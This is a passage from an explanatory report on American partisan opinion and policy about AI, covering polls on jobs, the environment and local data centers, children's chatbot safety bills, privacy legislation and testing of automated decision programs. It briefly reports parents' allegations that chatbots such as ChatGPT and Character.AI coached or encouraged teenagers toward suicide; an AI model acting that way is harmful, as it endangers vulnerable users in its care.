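No gap is wider than 6 points, and each has a margin of error of at least 6, so the poll doesn't establish a party difference on any of these concerns. Republicans chose loss of control from the list slightly more often than Democrats. But when the poll asked separately whether AI could become difficult to control, 76% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, which suggests the Republican lead on the list was mostly noise.

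The list left out the environment, where Annenberg's surveys found the widest gap, and that alone makes the parties look more alike. The format also matters, because someone who thinks AI will destroy some jobs and create others can tick "job losses" but would probably answer in Annenberg's surveys that the effects will be equally positive and negative.

Narrative Strategies' sample may also be unusually comfortable with AI. It consisted of volunteers, 38% of whom said they used AI at least once a day. In Annenberg's summer survey, which used a probability sample, only 16% had used it almost every day in the past month. The surveys' questions and populations differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

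Democrats and Republicans had nearly identical worries about AI, but they differed more on how fast to move. The same poll asked whether the country needed to move quickly on AI to lead the world or carefully to manage the risks. Majorities in both parties chose moving carefully, with 73% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. But 33% of Republicans wanted to move quickly, compared with 19% of Democrats, a gap of 14 points. Republicans seem to put more weight on leading the world, even when they see much the same dangers.

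### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce employment. About 7 in 10 said so in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, and 65% did in a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov. In the CBS poll, 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected fewer jobs, while 13% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans expected more. The poll used a volunteer panel and reported independents separately, but a gap of roughly 18 points is believable because Annenberg found a 16-point gap with a different method.

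The parties were closer on what AI companies want. Among Democrats, 83% said that replacing human workers was one of the companies' aims, as did 71% of Republicans. At least 15% of Republicans therefore thought companies wanted to replace workers but did not expect the number of jobs to fall. They may expect companies to fail to replace workers, or new jobs to appear elsewhere.

Some Republicans may also worry less about jobs because they trust the administration to step in. In the same poll, 52% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats thought U.S. government policy certainly or probably would make sure that AI was used appropriately. This 32-point gap, the widest in the poll, probably has a lot to do with which party was in power. The poll doesn't establish that this trust is why fewer Republicans fear for jobs.

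Democrats were also more worried than Republicans about their own jobs. Among employed adults in Annenberg's spring survey, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Age may account for some of this difference if more of the Democratic workers were in their thirties and forties. Among all adults, including those without jobs, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64.

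The gap largely disappears, however, on what the government should do, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans telling AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a high priority. People can want protection without being sure they will lose their jobs. Others are thinking of a particular threat. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate "24/7".

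"Protecting workers" is also a broad goal. It could mean retraining, unemployment pay, advance notice of layoffs or limits on replacing staff, which differ in who pays and how much they slow companies down. The White House's March framework includes workforce development, which would require little of AI companies. Democratic bills such as the No Robot Bosses Act would restrict employers directly. A Republican voter who rates protecting workers as very important could support either approach, so AP-NORC's result shows agreement on the goal but not necessarily on policy.

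Few people seem to want to protect jobs by ending AI development. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll released in September, found that Americans worried about jobs but were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, and wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

### The environment

AI affects the environment mainly through data centers, which use large amounts of electricity and often water for cooling. In September 2025, the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute (EPIC) and AP-NORC surveyed 3,154 adults, combining a probability sample with volunteers. EPIC (2025) reports that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 29% for cryptocurrency, 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. Livestock farming produces far more greenhouse gas than AI does, so some of the concern about AI probably comes from wariness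 of the technology itself.

The two organizations repeated the survey in 2026 and found that concern had grown. PBS News published the Associated Press story on the results as *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). That headline implies more agreement than other surveys from the same months support. In Annenberg's summer wave, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, and AP-NORC's poll later in September found Democrats more likely to want the government to prioritize minimizing that harm. Concern may well have risen in both parties without reaching the same level.

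Democrats and Republicans therefore differ in both their expectations and their priorities on the environment, while on jobs they differ only in their expectations. One likely reason is that the environment was a partisan subject long before AI. Republicans who already distrust environmental regulation may interpret a question about AI and the environment as a question about environmentalists.

Even so, few Republicans see AI as good for the environment. In Annenberg's summer survey, 17% expected a positive impact, only 5 points more than among Democrats, while 29% expected equally positive and negative effects and 16% were not sure. These last two groups have no firm belief that conflicts with Democrats' views, and evidence about a local river or power plant might persuade them either way.

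Age divided people more than party did on this subject. Among adults under 30, 67% expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. In the EPIC survey, younger Republicans were more likely than older ones to consider expanding clean energy important. If people keep their views as they age, the party gap on AI and the environment could shrink, though this would take decades and many things could prevent it.

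In the EPIC survey, 72% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, but only 38% would pay a carbon fee of $1 a month on their own energy use. Support for taxing companies for the carbon they emit was higher, at 56%. The fee and tax questions covered climate policy in general, so they are only a rough guide to views on AI. They do suggest that a rule making technology companies pay for cleaner power would be more popular than one that raised household bills.

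### Local data centers

Opposition to data centers rose quickly in both parties during 2026. Annenberg asked whether people would support or oppose building new ones in their area.

| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats opposed | 57% | 69% |
| Republicans opposed | 39% | 54% |
| *Gap* | *18 points* | *15 points* |
| Democrats strongly opposed | 37% | 54% |
| Republicans strongly opposed | 24% | 36% |
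| *Gap* | *13 points* | *18 points* |

By summer, majorities in both parties were opposed, although the Republican figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points and could be slightly under half. Opposition rose by a similar amount in both parties, so Republicans passed 50% and a bipartisan majority formed while the gap between the parties hardly changed.

Opposition to the buildings rose by 12.5 points (95% range 9.0 to 16.1) among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed both times, so the change was not due to differences in who took part. Among all adults, views of AI in general barely moved. The share who expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative was 42% in spring and 39% in summer, and the share who said government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes were within the margin of error.

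Other pollsters saw the same rise but described the politics differently. Parks (2026), in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, wrote that opposition to nearby centers had grown across the spectrum since January. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, wrote that attitudes had become more polarized over six months. Annenberg's figures show how both could be true. Opposition of any strength rose about equally in the two parties, while strong opposition rose more among Democrats. (The widening from 13 points to 18 is small enough to be chance, however.)

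Environmental worry can't explain all of the Republican opposition to local data centers. In the summer wave, 54% of Republicans opposed them and 37% expected AI to harm the environment, so at least 17% of Republicans opposed them without expecting that harm. Electricity prices are a plausible reason for some of this group, since 31% of Republicans told Annenberg in spring that AI would have a negative impact on household utility costs. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist in Pennsylvania, told Politico that data centers sound fine to people until they learn about the water and power involved, and then they adopt a "'not-in-my-backyard' mindset".

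Some people do object mainly to the location. In late August, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed a data center in their own community, but 51% thought building new ones was bad for the country, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). A town council could satisfy an objection to the location by refusing a permit. Satisfying someone who wants less construction everywhere would take a national law, such as the moratorium Sanders proposed, and polls about local projects don't measure support for such a law.

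Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement show most clearly the difference between support for AI development and support for a data center nearby. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes an October CNBC report that nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. But 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. Among all Republicans and Republican leaners, support was 24%, despite Trump's promises of jobs and lower taxes for towns that accept the centers. Among Democrats, 4% were in favor and 80% against.

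The distance in the question probably affects the answer. Politico asks about a data center within three miles, and in October half of Americans opposed one, up from 28% in January. CNBC asked about 10 miles and found 63% opposed. Distance alone would produce less opposition at 10 miles than at three, so differences in sampling or answer options must also matter. The rise within Politico's series is better evidence than any comparison between the two polls.

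By October, Politico found, Americans were also more likely to oppose a candidate who favored building data centers than to support one, whereas such candidates had a slight advantage in January. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that this affected the November results. The argument is reasonable because Democratic candidates had moved toward opposing the centers, but voters may have cared more about other issues, and many opponents of data centers were Democrats who would have voted for their party anyway. In a poll published after the election, on November 23, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, most voters still did not want a center near them.

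## Protecting children from AI chatbots and fake images

Ted Cruz wants light regulation of AI in general, but he co-wrote a bill that would give AI companies legal duties toward children. Hawley and many Democrats want stricter duties. In Annenberg's summer survey, majorities of both parties expected AI to harm children's safety online. During 2026, Senate committees approved several bills on children and chatbots with no recorded vote against them. By early October none had become law, and their supporters were still arguing over what the rules should require.

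### The harms

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character, often over weeks or months. Children can also use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT this way. At a Senate hearing in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had coached him toward it, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. The mother of a 14-year-old who died also attended the hearing. Her allegations concern Character.AI, a companion service. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

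Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families, Legis1 reported, so courts won't rule in those cases on whether the chatbots were to blame. The deaths in these cases explain much of the political urgency, but they don't show how often chatbots contribute to self-harm or help lonely teenagers.

Unlike chatbots, sexual deepfakes can harm children who have never used AI. A classmate can use a "nudify" tool to turn an ordinary photograph of a child into a fake nude, and parental controls on the victim's own account can't prevent it.

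### The law on fake images

The Take It Down Act is the main federal law on these images. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it, the House passed it 409–2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, with longer maximum sentences when the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such images, including deepfakes and copies, within 48 hours of a request, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice in the *Hays Post* (2026). If a platform misses the deadline, victims can report it to the FTC by following the agency's instructions in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America.

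For children, the deadline was the most important change, because older laws already banned sexually explicit fakes of identifiable minors. But a deadline only helps after someone has posted the image. Minnesota has tried to act earlier by banning nudification technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who thinks people should shun these apps and those who use them, argues that the ban is badly drafted, far too broad and unconstitutional. Software that can change the clothing in a photograph can often remove it, so a ban has to be worded narrowly enough to exclude ordinary photo editors.

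### What voters say they want

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, surveyed 2,000 voting-age Americans with YouGov in September 2025. The survey question was narrower than journalists often suggest when they report that 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters put child safety ahead of innovation.

For the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, YouGov asked people which of two options "should be a higher priority for Congress right now". One was "preventing states from passing their own AI laws", which the question described as laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth". The other was "passing guardrails to protect children from AI-related harms", with addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide as the examples. YouGov randomized the order of the options.

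Innovation therefore appeared only as a reason to block state laws. Respondents who cared about innovation but thought states should write their own laws had little reason to choose the first option. The second option listed terrible harms but didn't mention drawbacks, such as having to prove one's age. The institute, which called the results "a mandate" in its release, also had a stake in the answer. The poll is good evidence that voters in both parties rank protecting children above blocking state AI laws, but much weaker evidence of how they would weigh a particular safeguard against slower innovation.

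A poll by the child-safety group Common Sense Media asked about the trade-off more directly. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 86% of voters preferred an approach focused on protecting children and teenagers, while 7% preferred one that generally avoids regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. This sponsor, too, campaigns on the issue, but so few voters chose the second approach that gentler wording would probably not have reversed the result.

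The institute's other questions asked about specific rules.

| Proposal | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ban chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | 93% | 96% |
| Let families sue if an AI product contributed to harm to their child | 95% | 88% |
| Make AI companies act in their users' best interests, as doctors must | 93% | 92% |

Large majorities of both candidates' voters support all three, with gaps of 7 points or less between the two groups. Support would probably fall somewhat if the questions mentioned drawbacks, but it would have to fall by more than 35 points to lose the majority in either group.

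### The bills in Congress

Most proposals combine a few kinds of rules. An age check requires a company to determine whether a user is an adult by a more reliable method than asking for a birth date. A companion ban bars minors from using companion chatbots. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and regulators or courts decide later whether it did enough. A private right of action lets families sue over violations without waiting for officials to act. Some bills rely instead on parental controls.

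| Bill | Main backers | Main terms | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Age checks and a ban on AI companions for under-18s | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0 |
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Family accounts and parental consent | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey (D) | No chatbot advertising to minors; limits on chatbot memory | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
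| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | Duty of care for online platforms | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote |
| KIDS Act | Guthrie (R), Pallone (D) | "Reasonable policies" on some harms; parental controls | Passed the House, 267–117 |

The GUARD Act is the strictest bill on chatbots. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced it in October 2025, and its cosponsors range from the conservative Tom Cotton to the liberal Sheldon Whitehouse, according to U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026.

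Under the congressional committee's text, a company would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect. To get an account back, a user would have to prove they are an adult with an official ID or with age information that a bank, an app store or a device's operating system had already verified. The company would have to repeat the check periodically and lock out anyone under 18. All chatbots, not just companions, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human. Companies could be fined up to $250,000 per offense for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or encourages them to kill themselves.

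Cruz's CHATBOT Act would let children keep using chatbots under a parent's supervision. It would require companies to use the most protective settings by default. Companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor is on a family account, tell the parents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists supporters as politically different as the American Federation of Teachers and the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank.

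The House took longer to reach a deal. Its KIDS Act left committee in March 2026 with no Democratic votes. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, had reached a compromise with Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat. The new version added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, and the bill passed with 11 more votes than it needed.

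The two chambers have passed or approved different bills, so none has become law. The main difference is KOSA's duty of care, which the House left out and which members of both chambers call a red line, as Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on October 9. Shortly before that, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. One objection defeats such a request, and the Senate passed an earlier version 91–3 in 2024, so Paul's objection doesn't show that opposition is widespread. Republican leaders could have scheduled a full debate and vote instead. Hawley demanded a full debate and vote on the GUARD Act and threatened to force the issue if necessary, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will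 lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### A Texas law and a California law

State legislatures have moved faster. There were nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Two state laws that passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026 show how much states' approaches can differ.

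Republican-led Texas put its rules protecting children in a general AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The law prohibits AI systems intentionally designed to encourage self-harm, and chatbots that simulate sexual conversation while posing as a child. It also bans systems whose sole purpose is to produce sexual images of children or unlawful deepfakes. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

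Democratic-led California passed SB 243, a law specifically about companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referring users to a crisis service. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

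The Texas law requires intent, so a company that carelessly let its chatbot encourage suicide would probably not break it. The same company would break California's law if it had no prevention procedure, whatever it intended. California is stricter in that respect and gives families more power, but neither law bans companion chatbots for minors or makes companies check ages. Hawley's bill does both, so the strictest of the three measures has a Republican lead sponsor.

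### Age checks and privacy

Any rule that applies only to minors gives companies a reason to check users' ages. The GUARD Act would require every adult who wants a companion chatbot to prove their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank. Others may give up a lawful service because they don't want to link their identity to intimate conversations. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, warned that stored identity data would become "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals", Roll Call reported.

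The bill partly addresses this. Companies may collect only the data they need for the age check, must encrypt it in transit, can't sell or share it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They could also rely on an app store that already knows the user's age, and might never see an ID themselves. These limits reduce the damage from a breach, but they don't help adults who have no accepted proof of age or who want to stay anonymous.

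The KIDS Act has no general requirement to check ages, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in a post quoted by Roll Call that platforms would still collect more information about users' ages to protect themselves from liability.

Age checks for pornography sites produced the clearest party split. In August, the Senate Commerce Committee voted 15–13 along party lines for the SCREEN Act, which would require them, but it must vote again because of Senate attendance rules, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Democrats have supported age checks for chatbots, with every Democrat on the Judiciary Committee voting for the GUARD Act. Cruz defended the SCREEN Act by noting that the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law in 2025. That precedent is less useful for Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, because states may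 keep pornography from minors, but much of what a companion chatbot produces is lawful for a minor to read.

### Free speech and the duty of care

The constitutional argument over KOSA is about whether it regulates products or speech. Its supporters say it regulates products. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued that companies should answer for design choices that expose children to harmful material. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks KOSA's duty of care lets the government decide which lawful content is dangerous to minors, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

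Both descriptions fit parts of the bill. Switching off endless scrolling for children changes a product without targeting any opinion. But KOSA also covers harms such as eating disorders and depression, and cautious platforms might respond by removing even helpful discussions of them. According to K-12 Dive, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the duty "likely unconstitutional" and expected the resulting censorship to affect LGBTQ+ and disabled young people most. Blackburn has dismissed companies' claims that the rules are too complicated to follow ("we don't believe you"), but that doesn't address the concern about censorship.

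The opposition also crosses party lines. Cato and Paul distrust government power over speech in general, while the Center for Democracy and Technology also worries about minorities.

### Parents or the government

The GUARD Act's ban has no exception for parental consent, so a parent could not let an isolated 17-year-old use a companion chatbot, even if the parent thought it was helping. Senator Blumenthal argues for a firm rule because, in his view, the companies can no longer be trusted. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said at the committee's meeting, according to his office. The ban also protects children whose parents don't have the time or knowledge to supervise them.

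It is hard to decide what to ban. The bill's definition covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and responds to "emotional disclosures from the user". A general chatbot might meet that definition if a student using it for homework starts describing a breakup. Companies unsure whether their general chatbots are covered could also block minors from using them, even for schoolwork.

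The CHATBOT Act avoids this by leaving the decision to parents, but Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) objects that Congress would still be choosing how families supervise their children. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, likes parental controls but opposes age verification and blanket bans. Supervision can also backfire, because teenagers who know that a parent will be told may not mention suicidal thoughts, particularly if the parent is part of the problem.

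Cruz and Cantwell had a smaller version of the same disagreement over how long a chatbot should be allowed to remember a child's conversations. Cruz wanted parents to be able to allow a longer memory because it could help children learn a language. Cantwell thought unlimited memory was too risky for children.

### Who may sue, and under whose law

Congress is furthest from voters on whether families should be able to sue. About nine in ten supporters of each candidate told the Institute for Family Studies that they should, but the GUARD Act provides no private right of action. The U.S. attorney general could seek penalties, while state attorneys general could only ask a court to stop a violation. Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would have let individuals sue, but the Commerce Committee removed that provision, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Senate Commerce Committee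 Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

Families can still bring ordinary injury claims, as the parents who sued Character.AI did. A private right of action would make those cases easier, because a family could point to a specific duty the company had broken. It would also expose companies to many more suits, including weak ones that are cheaper to settle than to fight.

The argument over state law is mostly about whether federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed. The GUARD Act keeps state laws that are at least as protective, and Pallone says the KIDS Act is "a floor, not the ceiling". But a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general warned that the House bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez,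 a New York Democrat, cited their warning when she voted no. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that Blumenthal wants no preemption in the package, while Blackburn, his partner on KOSA, has negotiated with the White House over pairing children's protections with limits on state AI laws.

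## Privacy, automated decisions and claims of bias

In April 2026, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters how AI affects six areas of life, and they were most negative about privacy. Sixty-three percent said AI mostly hurts people's privacy, 13% said it mostly helps and 23% saw little difference. Fox's article didn't give exact figures by party, but it reported that Democrats and independents were more likely to say AI hurts than helps in all six areas, by double-digit margins.

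Republicans can't have been very positive about AI's effect on privacy either. Counting leaners, they made up 43% of the sample (Fox News, 2026), so even if every voter who answered "helps" had been a Republican, that would be only about 30% of them. Annenberg's summer survey gives more direct evidence, with 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expecting AI to harm privacy. Some of those Republicans probably view AI favorably anyway, since 53% of Republicans in the Fox poll did.

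Officials in both parties say they want to protect personal data. They disagree about who should enforce the rules and whether states may set stricter ones, and they disagree most about proposals on discrimination. Voters don't seem to divide in the same way.

### Two privacy bills that failed

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as medical records, and 22 states had passed general privacy laws by mid-2026. Congress has come close to a national law twice in recent years.

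The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have limited the personal data that companies could collect and barred them from using it to discriminate by race, sex and other protected traits. It passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee 53–2 but never reached a floor vote, as Legis1 reported. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken protections in her home state of California. Senator Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed it partly over individuals' right to sue, according to Osano, a privacy software company.

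Cantwell then wrote a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, with Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from the same state who chaired the House committee. A House subcommittee approved the bill on May 23, 2024. The effort collapsed before the full committee could vote in June, according to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*. Days before the scheduled vote, a new draft dropped the section on discrimination and algorithms, so the bill lost support among civil-rights groups. House Republican leaders also objected to the bill.

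Both committee votes against the 2022 bill came from California Democrats, so every Republican who voted supported a bill that banned discriminatory uses of data. They may have seen the ban as a fair compromise in return for a single national standard. By 2024 that compromise was no longer available, and Republicans wrote the next bill alone.

### The SECURE Data Act

Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, after a Republican working group had spent 15 months on it. The bill would let people have companies delete or correct their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used to make decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to handle sensitive data, such as health information and precise location. The bill would also set up a federal register of data brokers, the companies that trade in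 personal information (LaCasse, *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*).

Companies would have to limit data collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. Democrats object that each company chooses its own purposes. A shopping app could probably keep collecting purchase histories to train an AI model as long as it disclosed that use. Pallone told a hearing in June that AI "supercharges both the incentives to gather every bit of personal data" and the harm that could result.

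The larger dispute is about preemption, because the bill would override all state laws related to its provisions. Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that whether the law now protects Americans' data "depends entirely on which state they're in". A national law would give new rights to people in the 28 states without a general privacy law. But Pallone pointed out that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and end Californians' right to have all data brokers delete their data in one step, as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported. California's privacy agency and a coalition of 18 state attorneys general opposed the bill.

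Business groups want one set of rules because complying with different state laws is expensive, especially for small firms without lawyers on staff. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, testified that 21 of the 22 state laws share a core structure, but that states have added about 30 amendments. This supports a common standard, but doesn't settle how strict it should be or whether states may exceed it.

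The bill also has no private right of action, so only the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says they won't take on individual cases. A person whose deletion request a company ignored might then have no practical remedy. Republicans have generally rejected private rights of action in privacy bills.

Both parties can accept having no federal privacy law, which helps explain why shared worry hasn't produced one. Without a deal, the stronger state laws that Democrats favor stay in force, and Republicans avoid a new federal right to sue. A voter who says AI hurts privacy hasn't taken a position on whether federal law should override state laws or let people sue, so polls like Fox's put little pressure on either party to compromise.

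Even Republicans on the subcommittee had doubts about the bill. Representative Kat Cammack of Florida wanted to require opt-in consent before companies could share people's data. Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon questioned what consent means online, since he often scrolls through policies and clicks "yes".

Supporters argue that the bill's model is already bipartisan. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) notes that states led by each party have adopted similar provisions. In *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Hearing*, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican leaders said that Americans "across the political spectrum" want a national standard. But a state that passes such a law can strengthen it later, which the federal bill would prevent. In written testimony, Fitzgerald (2026) said that both parties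 had tried in earlier negotiations to write something stronger than the strongest state law, but she considers the new standard weaker than the weakest one.

The SECURE Data Act has not become law and, like the children's bills, is due to lapse in January. It had no Senate companion bill at the time of the hearing. ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026) warned in July that neither party could pass a privacy law without the other, whoever won the midterms. The Democrats' victory hasn't changed that, because Trump can still veto their bills. Pallone has said he still hopes for a compromise modeled on the 2022 and 2024 bills.

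In *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy services, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. Some Democrats are now as worried about the government's use of data as about companies'. On December 3, Representative April McClain Delaney of Maryland introduced a bill to let Americans hold the Trump administration accountable for how it treats their personal data, according to her office's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026). A Republican who would support limits on technology companies has much less reason to support this bill.

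### Testing programs that make decisions

Under the SECURE Data Act, people could opt out of some automated decisions, but companies wouldn't have to assess the risks of their data practices. In summer 2025, University of Maryland researchers asked the public about much stronger rules for AI programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job, medical coverage or government benefits.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports the survey, which 1,202 adults took between July 30 and August 7. Respondents first read a briefing on AI's benefits and the concerns about it. For most proposals, they then read arguments for and against and rated how convincing each was. They scored the proposal from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10 ("very acceptable") before saying whether they favored or opposed it. Experts from each side had reviewed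 the text for accuracy and balance.

The main proposal was a test that a new decision-making program would have to pass before going into general use. The government or an approved independent body would check whether the program followed regulations and good professional practice, kept data secure and treated groups without unintended bias. A second proposal would let the government audit programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. A third would make companies tell the government, on request, what data they had used to train a program and how they had obtained it.

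| Share in favor | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Government audits of programs in use | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 83% | 78% | 75% |

Large majorities of both parties supported all five proposals, and the gaps between the parties were small enough to be due to chance. Smaller majorities of independents also supported them. Overall support had changed by no more than 4 points since a similar survey in March 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

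This is better evidence than a one-line question, because respondents had read that regulation could slow innovation and raise prices. Many took those warnings seriously. The table shows the share of each party that found each argument about the test very or somewhat convincing. The figures come from the questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

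| Argument | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| **For the test** | | |
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | 86% |
| Companies cut corners on safety to get ahead | 86% | 84% |
| Errors have already done irreversible harm | 86% | 84% |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers for profit | 85% | 83% |
| AI treats racial minorities, older people and women worse | 77% | 79% |
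| **Against the test** | | |
| Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 65% | 57% |
| The private sector can respond faster | 69% | 60% |
| Existing law already makes companies liable | 66% | 60% |
| The market will solve the problem | 66% | 54% |
| Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 73% | 69% |

The parties differed more on the arguments against the test than on the arguments for it. Republicans were 12 points more likely than Democrats to trust the market to solve the problem, but they supported the test just as strongly. The argument about errors included the example of a program that had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and some of them lost their homes. Examples like this may have mattered more to Republicans than a general preference for markets.

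Both parties found the argument about discrimination less convincing than the other arguments for the test, and the gap between them was only 2 points. The warning about officials' bias was the most convincing argument against the test in both parties. Republican and Democratic voters thus seem to share some concern about discriminatory software and some suspicion of the people who would correct it. The survey results provide no evidence that voters in the two parties agree less when the subject is discrimination.

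However, the test combined bias checks with data security and compliance with the law. A respondent who cared only about hacking could favor the test, so the 84% and 81% don't measure support for a separate rule against discrimination.

The survey may also overstate support for regulation among Republicans in general. Its sample came from volunteer web panels, and its briefing listed things that had gone wrong with AI and compared the proposed test to drug testing, which most people already accept. In Annenberg's probability sample, which received no briefing, only 58% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans matched Democrats in their support for the test, but overall support was 74% in the most Republican states and 85% in the most Democratic ones. Independents in the Republican states may have been more opposed, or Republicans there may differ from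 those elsewhere.

The 84% therefore measures what Republicans say after some reading and without cues from party leaders. Their representatives have not acted on that view. The closest bill in Congress is the Algorithmic Accountability Act from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, which would require companies to assess the effects of high-risk programs and fix the problems they find. Its requirements would be less demanding for companies than the government test that most Republicans in the survey favored.

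### Two meanings of bias

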